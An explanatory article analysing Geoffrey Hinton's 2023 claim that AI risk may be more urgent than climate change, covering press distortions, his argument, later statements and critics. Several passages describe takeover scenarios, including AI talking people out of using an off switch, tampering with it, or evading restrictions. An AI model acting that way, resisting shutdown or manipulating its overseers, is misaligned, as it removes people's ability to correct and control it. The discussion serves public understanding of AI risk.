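# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 claim that AI risk may be more urgent than climate change

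## What Hinton said in May 2023 and how it was reported

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that the threat from artificial intelligence (AI) "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. A few days earlier he had announced that he was leaving Google after ten years so that he could speak freely about the dangers of a technology he had helped to create. He explained the comparison by saying that people know they could halt climate change if they stopped burning carbon, but they don't know what would make AI safe. He made the remark to Martin Coulter of the news agency Reuters, which published it on 5 May in *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). Newspapers and websites around the world repeated it within days. Several of them reported it as a claim that AI is the bigger danger, which is not what Hinton had told Coulter.

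### Hinton and the departure from Google

Hinton was then 75 and had worked on neural networks for about fifty years. A neural network is a computer program that passes information through many simple units, somewhat as a brain passes signals between cells, and it learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. In 1986 he co-wrote "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", which became a milestone in the field. Its method, backpropagation, works backwards from a network's mistake to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to make the mistake smaller. Engineers still train chatbots this way. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate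 Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, reported that he received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on Monday 1 May 2023. Hinton wrote on Twitter that day that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly; DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported both remarks. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), an interview that began minutes after the news came out, he also gave more ordinary reasons, saying that he was finding the technical work harder at his age and that anyone who works for a company censors himself a little. A week later, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), the interviewer Hari Sreenivasan asked what he could say now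 that he could not have said before. "Not much, really," Hinton answered. He complained that everybody wanted to tell the story as a protest against Google, which was "more or less the opposite of the truth".

Hinton had only recently become alarmed, having long assumed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. On PBS he described what had changed his mind. PaLM, a Google chatbot, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had been using as a test of whether such systems understood anything. Chatbots also seemed to hold thousands of times more general knowledge than a person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so he suspected that they had a better way of learning. Many copies of one model can also study different data and then pool what they have learned by copying numbers between them, while people have to explain things to one another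 in sentences.

Hinton told PBS that by "the existential threat" he meant the chance that AI systems become more intelligent than people and "get control". He distinguished this from lost jobs and faked videos, though he called those threats severe as well. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and an AI takeover is when AI smarter than people takes control from them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a permanent AI takeover would count even if nobody died.

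### From EmTech to the Reuters interview

Hinton had already compared AI with climate change when he spoke to Coulter. On Wednesday 3 May, at the EmTech Digital conference at the MIT Media Lab, MIT Technology Review recorded his conversation with its AI editor, Will Douglas Heaven, in front of an audience. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said he had no "nice, simple solution" to offer. He wished that AI were "like climate change", where it is clear what people should do, even though it is painful. He was complaining that AI lacks the kind of remedy that climate change has, and he did not rank the two risks until the Friday.

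Hinton began by telling Coulter that he would not like to "devalue" climate change or tell people that they shouldn't worry about it. He called it "a huge risk too", implying that AI was also one.

Hinton then made the comparison: "But I think this might end up being more urgent." He hedged with "think" and "might", and "end up being" refers to the future, so he was not claiming that AI was already the more urgent problem in May 2023. "This" is vague. Coulter explained it as the possibility that machines become more intelligent than humans and take control of the planet, and four days later Hinton told PBS that superintelligence taking over was "the main thing I'm talking about". The claim is therefore about an AI takeover, and does not compare climate change with chatbots that spread falsehoods or put people out of work.

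The key word in Hinton's claim is "urgent". Urgency is how soon people must act to avert a harm, while severity is how bad the harm would be. A parking meter about to run out is more urgent than a shortfall in one's pension, but much less severe. Hinton did not define the word for Reuters, so this reading rests on ordinary usage, but it fits his later remark in the interview that the risk is "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now".

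Hinton explained that with climate change it is "very easy to recommend what you should do", because if people stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be okay". With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear". In other words, climate change has a known remedy, meaning an action that experts agree would remove the danger if people took it, whether or not politics allows it. Hinton was saying that the remedy is easy to recommend, not that giving up fossil fuels would be easy. Two days earlier he had called it painful, but the Reuters quotations lack that qualification and sound more casual as a result. He also did not explain why the lack of a remedy makes a danger more urgent rather than just harder to deal with.

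Hinton also rejected the best-known proposal of the moment, a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. An open letter had called for the pause in March, and Elon Musk, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had signed it. Hinton told Coulter the idea was "utterly unrealistic". He explained why in other interviews that week. He told the BBC that if everyone in the United States stopped, China would get a big lead. At EmTech he said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but he thought it naive to expect this while companies and countries compete. DW even quoted him as saying that scientists should not expand AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

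Hinton told Reuters that a six-month pause was not feasible. He also had a second objection, telling the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term. The feasibility objection is a little inconsistent with his remark about carbon, since he counted ending the use of fossil fuels as a remedy even though the world has yet to do it. But a six-month pause would hardly have removed the danger from AI, so the two are not truly comparable.

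Hinton called for "a lot of resources" to go into research on what people can do about the risk, though Reuters reported no specific sum. He thought that politicians as well as technology leaders had to be involved. In a tweet the same day, quoted in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), he said that development should continue but that "comparable resources" should go into making AI safe. On PBS he put the existing split at roughly 99 per cent for development and 1 per cent for people who worry about the dangers, and said that it should be more like half and half. These percentages were figures of speech more than measurements, but they show how large a change he wanted.

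### What the interview leaves out

Hinton did not give Reuters a probability or a date for an AI takeover. On the day his departure became public, The Spectator asked him how likely it was that AI would wipe out billions of people. "I don't want to give a number," he said. When the interviewer pressed him, he offered what he called a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal: someone who faces two alternatives and has very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 per cent. The figure expresses ignorance, and it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate.

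Hinton told The Spectator that AI might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He gave Wired the same range, which Kahla repeated in *AI’s threat to humanity* for the South African newspaper The Citizen. The range is a guess about when AI will become smarter than people, not when it might take over. On PBS he compared prediction to looking into fog, and thought the wall of fog was about five years ahead.

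Hinton also did not tell Reuters that AI would do more damage than climate change, though this is less clear-cut. He compared the two by how "urgent" they were, and his reason concerned what people can do about each danger, not how much harm either would cause. Still, he placed himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" and described climate change only as a huge risk. A reader could reasonably infer that he thought AI was the worse of the two, and perhaps he did.

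### How the press changed the wording

Reuters put "more urgent" in quotation marks in its headline and kept the hedge "may be", and Coulter's first sentence said AI "could pose" the more urgent threat. Most outlets that ran the story kept this wording. *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be more urgent*, a page on the American site Straight Arrow News (SAN), lists nearly identical headlines from the South China Morning Post, The Japan Times, The Globe and Mail, The Print and The Jerusalem Post. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 wrote "more pressing", which keeps the meaning, but dropped the "may be".

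Journalists made larger changes when they rewrote the story. On Monday 8 May Fortune published Daniel's article, whose headline had Hinton calling AI "a bigger threat than climate change". Daniel went further in the text, writing, "Even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to A.I." The next paragraph quoted Hinton telling Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change and that it was a huge risk. Only people who read past the headline could see that the summary and the quotation disagreed.

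Several more versions appeared the next day. Das's *AI is a more urgent risk than climate change* (2023), in the Indian outlet Firstpost, presented what Hinton had described as a possibility as something he believed was already true. Das also wrote that Hinton believes AI's dangers "are even greater", which is a claim about severity rather than urgency. Tech Newsday's *Hinton says AI a greater threat than climate change* (2023) also shifted from urgency to severity in its headline, although the article included a "may" and reproduced the quotations.

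PBS came closer to what Hinton had said. Christiane Amanpour introduced the 9 May interview with the words "might be even more urgent than climate change, if you can imagine that". However, Sreenivasan never asked Hinton about the comparison, and Hinton gave no reasons for it. Climate change came up only as something that AI would help scientists understand. Hinton instead drew a parallel with global nuclear war, which rival powers worked together to prevent during the Cold War because none of them wanted it.

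Other writers changed the claim less but still slanted it. Kahla kept "more urgent" in the headline, as a question, but put the subheading "Which is worse: AI or climate change?" over the part of the article that reports the comparison. Hinton had said that he wouldn't like to tell people not to worry about climate change, and that it was a huge risk too. HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* shortened this to "I wouldn't like to say that", leaving out his plainest statement that climate change is dangerous.

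By the autumn, the stronger version of the claim was appearing without Hinton's original words. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023), published by Fortune on 10 October 2023, covered a television interview that Hinton had given to 60 Minutes. The phrase "bigger threat" appears in the photo caption, in a subheading and in the text, where Hogg wrote that Hinton had told Reuters he thought AI "had become a bigger threat to humans than climate change". This paraphrase drops the original "might" and changes "end up being" to "had become". Hogg did not quote the Reuters interview, so the article gave readers nothing to check the paraphrase against.

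Changing "more urgent" to "bigger" changes the evidence needed to support the claim. A critic could dispute that AI is more urgent by arguing that superintelligence is a long way off or that a workable remedy already exists. Neither argument would refute the claim that AI is the bigger threat, because a danger can be distant and fixable and still be the worst. Settling that claim would require comparing the damage from an AI takeover with the damage from climate change, which Hinton did not attempt in the Reuters interview. The reason he gave was about whether a remedy is known, which does not show how much damage a danger would do without one. The press version therefore attributes to Hinton a larger claim that he gave no argument for. It also encourages readers to shift their worry, and perhaps their money, from climate change to AI, although he had begun his answer by saying that he did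 not want to devalue climate change.

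## Hinton's argument and how he has restated it since

Hinton gave Reuters his argument in a few sentences and left one step out. With that step supplied, and with the rest put as strongly as his words allow, it runs like this:

1. AI may become smarter than people and take control from them, perhaps permanently.
2. This may happen soon enough that people need to work on preventing it now.
3. Climate change has a known remedy, which is to stop burning carbon.
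4. An AI takeover has no known remedy.
5. Finding a remedy takes time, and nobody can say how much.
6. So work on preventing an AI takeover may be more urgent than work on climate change.

Hinton stated the first four premises but not the fifth, which the conclusion requires. The argument does not depend on how severe the risks are.

### How a missing remedy makes a problem more urgent

Suppose two bridges carry the same traffic and will both become unsafe in ten years. Each repair takes two years once engineers know what to do. They already know how to fix the first bridge, so a crew can wait eight years and still finish on time. No existing method works on the second, and inventing one might take one year or nine, so the research should start now. The bridges are equally dangerous and have the same deadline, but the second is more urgent because nobody knows how long it will take to find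 a way to repair it.

The latest safe date to start working on a threat is the deadline minus the time needed to find a remedy and the time needed to apply it. The time needed to find one is close to zero for climate change, but nobody knows how long it would take for an AI takeover, which is a reason to start early.

But this sum also shows a gap in Hinton's argument, because he considers the time needed to find a remedy and ignores the time needed to apply it. If the first bridge needed nine and a half years of work, the crew would have to start almost at once, even though they knew exactly what to do. Replacing the world's coal, oil and gas is that kind of job. A known remedy makes climate change less urgent only if there is plenty of time left to apply it. Hinton's argument therefore needs an AI takeover to be close compared with the deadlines for cutting emissions, which is a stronger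 claim than the second premise appears to make.

There may also be no remedy to find, in which case the research would be wasted. Hinton admitted this possibility in June 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO. He said that making AI safe "might be hopeless", but that it would be "sort of crazy" for people to go extinct because they couldn't be bothered to try (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). That is a fair answer as long as the research has some real chance of success.

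### Why not just stop building it?

The argument depends most on the contrast between the third and fourth premises, but "stop building AI" is as easy to say as "stop burning carbon". It would also work at least as well, since an AI that nobody builds can't take over. Hinton had granted at EmTech that stopping might be rational. A remedy can be known without being politically feasible, so AI has a known remedy too, and the fourth premise is false as it stands.

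Hinton replies that people will not stop, for several reasons. The first is that AI is too useful. He told PBS that it would read medical scans, help design more efficient solar cells, predict floods and improve the understanding of climate change. He made the point again in a July 2025 interview on the One Decision podcast, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, saying that nuclear weapons are "only good for blowing things up" while AI is mostly good.

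He also told Bartlett that no country that sells weapons will want to stop, because AI is "good for battle robots". The European Union's AI rules exempt military uses. Brown reported that he said at EmTech that in a capitalist system "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft", and that the same is true of the United States and China.

Rivalry does the least to repair the argument, because it also holds back action on climate change. Oil companies compete, and a country that gives up cheap fuel on its own pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. If "stop burning carbon" counts as a remedy despite this rivalry, then rivalry is no reason to reject "stop building AI" as one.

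Military demand gives Hinton's argument a little more support. Giving up coal unilaterally loses a country money, while giving up AI unilaterally may leave it afraid of losing a war. Hinton added on One Decision, when comparing AI with nuclear weapons, that nobody could check what other countries were developing without access to all their servers. The same contrast applies to carbon, since coal mines are hard to hide. He didn't mention that any country that burns less carbon slows warming slightly, while one company that quits AI achieves little if its rivals carry on. These differences make AI harder to stop than carbon emissions, but only by degree.

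Hinton's best reason is that AI is useful. People want fossil fuels for energy, which they can get from other sources, but they want AI for its intelligence, which Hinton thinks is also what makes it dangerous. So the world could stop burning fossil fuels and keep most of the benefits, but if it stopped building AI, it would lose the benefits along with the danger. Hinton has not put it this way, but it suggests a better version of the two premises: climate change has a known remedy that preserves most of the benefits, and no such remedy is known for AI takeover.

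This version is easier to defend, but it is a weaker claim. It shows that stopping would mean giving up a lot, which is different from not knowing what to do, and anyone who thought a takeover likely might willingly accept that loss. The loss may also be smaller than Hinton implies. A program that reads scans or predicts floods does not have to be smarter than people at everything, so a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow many of his examples.

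Hinton's pessimism about stopping AI development is also in tension with his optimism about cooperation. He has said since 2023 that governments will work together against a takeover because none of them wants one, which raises the question of why they couldn't also agree to stop. He gave something like an answer in a December 2025 interview with Hejuan Zhao, founder of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (Zhao 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He said that countries will never help each other make AI smarter, but he thought that keeping AI from wanting control was a more or less separate problem. Each country could test methods on its own best system and share what worked without revealing how the system was built. Governments could then cooperate on safety without giving up the race, but only if the two problems are as separate as he thinks,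 which is a large assumption that he offered no evidence for.

### The contrast without the ranking

Hinton does not seem to have ranked AI above climate change again after 5 May 2023. He again contrasted their remedies in October 2024, and since then he has mostly used climate change as a parallel.

On PBS in May 2023, Hinton urged an equal split of spending between building AI and controlling it. Even that split would have taken nothing from climate work.

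On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The omission of climate change is weak evidence of Hinton's view, because "such as" introduces examples and he was signing a group's text. The statement also doesn't support ranking the risks, because "alongside" puts AI level with the others.

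Hinton restated the comparison most clearly on the night he won the Nobel Prize, in a phone call transcribed as the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Adam Smith, calling for the prize's website, asked what would allay his fears about AI. Hinton replied that the problem was "rather different from climate change", where "everybody knows what needs to be done". He said that political will was lacking on climate and that large companies making big profits were unwilling to act. With AI, people had much less idea of what would happen or what to do about it, and he wished he had a "simple recipe".

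This version is better than the one he gave Reuters, because nobody could take it to mean that ending the use of fossil fuels is easy. He also came closer to explaining the urgency, saying that people had "the next few years" to work out whether they could deal with the threat of a takeover. He wanted governments to make the big companies spend much more on safety research. But he did not say which of the two problems was more urgent, or which was worse.

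### Climate change as a parallel

By 2025 Hinton was using climate change for a different purpose, to explain what the public could do about AI. When Bartlett asked him what an ordinary person could do, he said there wasn't much. He said the outcome on climate change would depend on whether governments could control the energy companies' lobbyists, not on people "separating out the plastic bags from the compostables", and that all people could do about AI was press their governments to make the big companies work on safety. He told One Decision that the public had needed to worry about climate change before politicians could stand up to the oil companies, and he made much the same comparison when speaking to Zhao.

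The parallel is compatible with the contrast, since two problems can have the same politics while only one has a known remedy. But it weakens the contrast, because if lobbying can block a known remedy, finding one for AI would not be enough. Hinton seems to think that AI companies have the wrong incentives too. In March 2026 he said that they were focused on short-term profits instead of where the technology would end up (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

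He has also suggested that AI could help with climate change and might even solve it, according to CBS News' 2025 article *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. If he believes this, he has little reason to treat AI risk and climate change as competing causes.

### What the 10 to 20 per cent refers to

Hinton refused to give a probability in May 2023, but by 2025 he was giving one regularly. Fortune quoted his "wild guess" of a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He gave Bartlett the same figure for the chance that AI will "wipe us out", and said it was "just gut". In July 2025, speaking by video link to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, he accepted a figure of about 20 per cent for the chance that AI "devours all of us" within 20 years. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he added that such numbers are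 "all just gut feelings".

A takeover need not mean extinction, so one figure can't easily fit both. This imprecision matters less because Hinton never claimed to have calculated anything. A probability also can't establish urgency by itself. A 15 per cent chance of disaster next year calls for immediate action, while the same chance spread over a century may leave decades for research. Of these three versions, only the one from Geneva includes a date.

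### Benevolent AI as the "only hope"

In his 2025 interviews, Hinton also began to describe what a remedy would require. On One Decision, he said he saw no chance of stopping AI and that the "only hope" was to build a benevolent superintelligent AI that doesn't want to get rid of people. He compared present systems to a tiger cub, which is a fine pet only if its owner can be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up.

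He argued that simpler fixes would not be enough. An off switch would fail because an AI much smarter than people could talk the person in charge out of using it, or could interfere with the switch. He told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is difficult because people's values conflict. Choosing the training data more carefully would help, since companies now train chatbots on nearly everything they can find, including "the diaries of serial killers", but he didn't think it would solve the whole problem.

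Hinton proposed to Zhao that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and she wouldn't switch off her concern for the child even if she could. Similarly, he argued, an AI that cared about people more than itself could rewrite its own code but wouldn't want to remove that concern. If one such AI went wrong, the others could restrain it. He had mentioned mothers and babies to Bartlett in June, but told Zhao that he had held the full view for only a few months.

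This is still a research goal, since Hinton described what a safe superintelligence would want but gave no method for making it want that. On One Decision, he said of benevolence in general, "We don't know how to do that." He therefore still holds the fourth premise, but in a changed form. In 2023 he told Reuters that it was not at all clear what people should do, but by the end of 2025 he thought he knew what they should look for.

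### "More urgent" in December 2025

Hinton used the phrase "more urgent" again in the conversation with Zhao, this time to compare other AI risks with a takeover. Recalling why he had spoken out in 2023, he said, "There're all sorts of risks that are more urgent," referring to bad actors misusing AI. He had focused on a takeover because it was the risk people didn't seem to understand.

Misuse could be more urgent than a takeover, and a takeover more urgent than climate change, so the two rankings are compatible, but "urgent" is hard to define in a way that fits both. In 2023 Hinton said AI risk might be more urgent than climate change because nobody knew the remedy. That reason doesn't fit misuse well, because he has suggested remedies for some of it. He told PBS that governments should punish undeclared AI fakes as they punish counterfeit money, and he said in Geneva that companies that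 make biological sequences to order should check that they are not producing something dangerous.

In December 2025, he most likely meant that misuse is already happening or will happen first. He had told Bartlett that misuse accounts for "all of the short term risks", and had called joblessness "a fairly urgent short term threat". But by that standard, climate change would also be more urgent than an AI takeover, because it is already doing harm and no AI has taken over. The 2023 claim therefore holds only if "urgent" means how soon people must start work, not how soon the damage arrives. It would be unfair to hold Hinton to one definition across two unscripted interviews, but anyone who quotes the claim has to decide which one they mean.

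### Less time, and calls to slow down

During 2026 Hinton put more weight on the shortage of time. His earlier estimates had not moved steadily in one direction. In June 2025 he told Bartlett that superintelligence was probably 10 to 20 years away, no sooner than the five to 20 years he had given in 2023 for AI becoming smarter than people. That December he told Zhao that it would come "even sooner than I expected" because of the money and talent going into AI.

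In September 2026 he joined Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors. They urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The following month he told the Guardian that people had "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He was guessing how long people have to prepare, not when a takeover would happen, but the guess makes his second premise much stronger than it was in 2023.

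In the same interview, Hinton responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that the 10 to 20 per cent figure had no scientific basis. Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That comparison is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it has no bearing on whether climate change is less urgent.

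In an October podcast, Hinton also argued that companies should have to show that an advanced AI is safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he insisted that AI development will not stop and that there may be only a year or two left to prepare. On 13 October, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Neither measure would remove the danger of a takeover, so neither is the kind of remedy his argument requires.

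The larger change was over slowing AI down. "I don't believe we're going to slow it down," Hinton had told Bartlett in June 2025. In September 2026 he joined calls for a slowdown, according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026). Two months later, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News placed him "definitely" in the camp that wants to slow AI down fast. The description is hers, but he told her that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for continuing in case China gets there first.

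Hinton may support slowing AI development only to allow time for research, not as a step towards stopping it. Even so, his support for a slowdown weakens his old reply to the objection about stopping. Rivalry with China was one of his main reasons for thinking that nobody could hold AI back, but he no longer accepts it as a reason for a company to race ahead. He also seems less sure about the benefits. TechRadar took the headline of a November 2026 article from his own words about AI: *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. If that is possible, AI's usefulness can't settle whether people should stop building it.

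## What critics answered

Few of Hinton's critics in 2023 responded to his comparison between AI and climate change. Some spoke before Reuters published it on 5 May, and were responding to the warnings he had given since leaving Google. Others responded to the Statement on AI Risk at the end of the month. Their objections are still relevant to the comparison, because most are about which dangers people should deal with first.

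### Harms that AI already does

On 2 May Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked Hinton whether he wished he had given more support to whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI group and lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google said she had resigned. Hinton answered that her concerns were "rather different" from his own and not "as existentially serious" as AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

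Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) described those concerns. Gebru and her colleagues had warned that models trained on text from sites such as Reddit, where 67 per cent of users were men, would learn and spread the prejudices in it. In an earlier study, she and the researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for white men. Police have arrested people based on false matches. In 2023 officers held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a robbery and carjacking. The case against her later collapsed.

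Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, answered Hinton's remark about Gebru. She had organised Google staff against a military drone contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, a Fast Company Middle East interview from 5 May 2023, she called it "stunning" that anyone would say these harms, which fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work, weren't existential. She heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." She was responding to his CNN interview and his wider warnings, not to the climate comparison, which Reuters published the same day.

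Hinton and Whittaker disagreed partly because they used "existential" differently. Hinton meant a risk to humanity as a whole, which biased software does not pose, while Whittaker meant harms that threaten the lives of the people they affect. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton that summer whether he stood by the remark, he said that AI replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias, but that bias was happening now and people needed to confront it "urgently". He conceded a good deal to his critics by leaving open that present harms might be more urgent, even though he ranked a takeover as more severe. His answer also fits poorly with the Reuters interview, because climate change is happening now too.

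*A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on 3 May that Margaret Mitchell was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade at Google, especially when Gebru left. Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, had lost her own job soon after Gebru. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She too was answering his wider warnings, two days before the climate comparison appeared.

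Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. On CNN he said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that this was true "if personal ease is your metric", but that staff who organise together have more effect. In the 2025 podcast that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton admitted that he had been slow to see the takeover risk and that others had recognised it 20 years earlier. Hinton's replies don't fully answer Mitchell, since he could have spoken about discrimination without taking a side on Gebru's dismissal. But her complaint is about his conduct, and he could still be right about the takeover risk.

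### Who controls AI, and who could unplug it

Whittaker's main argument was that a handful of corporations have the power to decide what AI does and whom it serves, and that talk of conscious machines drew attention away from them. Hinton had told CNN almost the opposite, that technology companies were the most likely to work out how to keep AI "under control". He explained to PBS a week later that developers need to run many small experiments on a system as they build it, and that philosophers can't do this for them. He was considering whether companies have the skill to control AI, not whether they have a reason to, which was Whittaker's concern. Her argument is stronger on this point, and by 2026 Hinton himself was complaining that the companies cared mostly about short-term profits.

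Whittaker also proposed that workers refuse together to build a system, saying that "without people doing it, it doesn't happen". This is a way of stopping AI, which Hinton thought impossible. His usual objection, that rivals in China would carry on, is stronger when the danger is an AI takeover than when it is the harms Whittaker had in mind. A strike that ends one company's surveillance contract does some good even if a rival signs a similar one, but a single laboratory that carries on could be enough for a takeover.

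Whittaker doubted that AI would take over. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and she pointed out that they run on physical servers, which people can unplug. She added that data centres can flood as the climate changes, or run out of cooling water. This was the closest she came to addressing Hinton's comparison with climate change. Fast Company's interviewer then suggested that fear of AI was distracting people from "actual threats like climate change", and she agreed that it was a distraction from "what's real on the ground".

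Hinton's case does not depend on AI being conscious, since a machine could take control without feeling anything. He told PBS that bringing sentience into the discussion "just clouds the issue". He argued that AI would talk people out of unplugging it, having learned manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written. O'Brien reported him saying at EmTech that even systems that could not pull levers themselves could "get us to pull levers". Flooding a building would be an even weaker safeguard than unplugging, because one model can run on 10,000 different pieces of hardware, as Hinton had told PBS, and the loss of one site need not stop it. But his argument about unplugging assumes an AI far more capable than any in 2023, and Whittaker was right that people could switch off the systems that existed then.

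### Borrowed credibility and divided attention

The Statement on AI Risk drew a different objection from Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact at the AI company Hugging Face. She argued that naming extinction by AI beside tangible risks such as climate change gives it undeserved weight and diverts attention from existing problems. The statement names pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change, so her mention of climate change fits Hinton's remark to Reuters better than the statement itself. However, the statement's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, also made the climate comparison. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #5*, it quoted Hinton's words to Reuters and added that AI risk, like climate change, "will require coordination to solve".

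The objection is fair as a warning about rhetoric, because naming AI risk and climate change in the same sentence can make the evidence for them look more equal than it is. Climate scientists have thermometer records going back to the 19th century, while nobody has observed an AI takeover. But the objection does not show that the danger from AI is fictional. Hinton also contrasted the two risks, which makes it harder to accuse him of passing one off as the other.

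Critics mostly asserted, rather than showed, that the fear of extinction takes attention from other problems. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, came closest to explaining how it might. Published in Noema magazine in answer to the statement, it argued that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and it counted climate change among the problems that could lose out. What governments did next is mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme dangers, but the international summit that Britain held two days later was mostly about extreme dangers. Neither shows anything about attention to climate change.

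Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics of the statement that attending only to present harms would be reckless, and so would ignoring them. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* printed his reply alongside criticism from Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it hid harms including exploited labour, stolen data and "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption". The linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge that day, accusing the industry of shouting about a monster to hide practices that included "profligate energy usage", as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

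Self-interest is a poor explanation for Hinton's own signature, since he had just left the industry, and the warning could be true whatever his motive. The point about energy is more useful. Hinton spoke of AI and climate change as separate problems, but if building AI adds to emissions, letting it grow makes climate change worse.

Another answer to the statement almost directly opposed Hinton's reasoning, although it did not address him. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the teaching group fast.ai published the next day, argued that people have collective control over AI's future, perhaps more than they have over climate change. It also argued for putting present harms first because people can reduce them now, without waiting for "some unpredictable scientific advance", whereas Hinton treated the lack of a known remedy as the reason for urgency.

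Hinton and his critics can both be right, because they are asking for different things. Laws and money bring immediate results when the remedy is known, and every delay does some harm. Problems with no known remedy need early research. A government could pass a privacy law and fund safety research in the same year. The two proposals conflict only over a resource that both need, such as a legislature's time.

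### AI scientists who doubted the danger

Some researchers thought there was little reason for urgency. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of modern chatbots, told O'Brien that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Hinton had invested in Gomez's company, Cohere. Gomez spoke before the climate comparison appeared. He was describing the models of 2023, so his point about their abilities has dated faster than the critics' other arguments.

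Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, had doubted the danger for longer, and in 2015 he likened worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he answered the Statement on AI Risk in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but he acknowledged other risks, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. He weighed these against safer cars, better healthcare and cheaper food. The letter does not mention climate change.

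Ng borrowed one argument from the investor Marc Andreessen, who had pointed out that new technologies tend to set off panics. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever. This is weak evidence, because a list of false alarms leaves out justified ones, such as the alarm over nuclear weapons. Ng's question about how AI would cause the harm Hinton fears is much better. Hinton's answer, Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, was that AI knows how to program and so will find ways around the restrictions people place on it. That is a reason for worry, but it doesn't explain how events would unfold, and it assumes that the AI would want something people don't.

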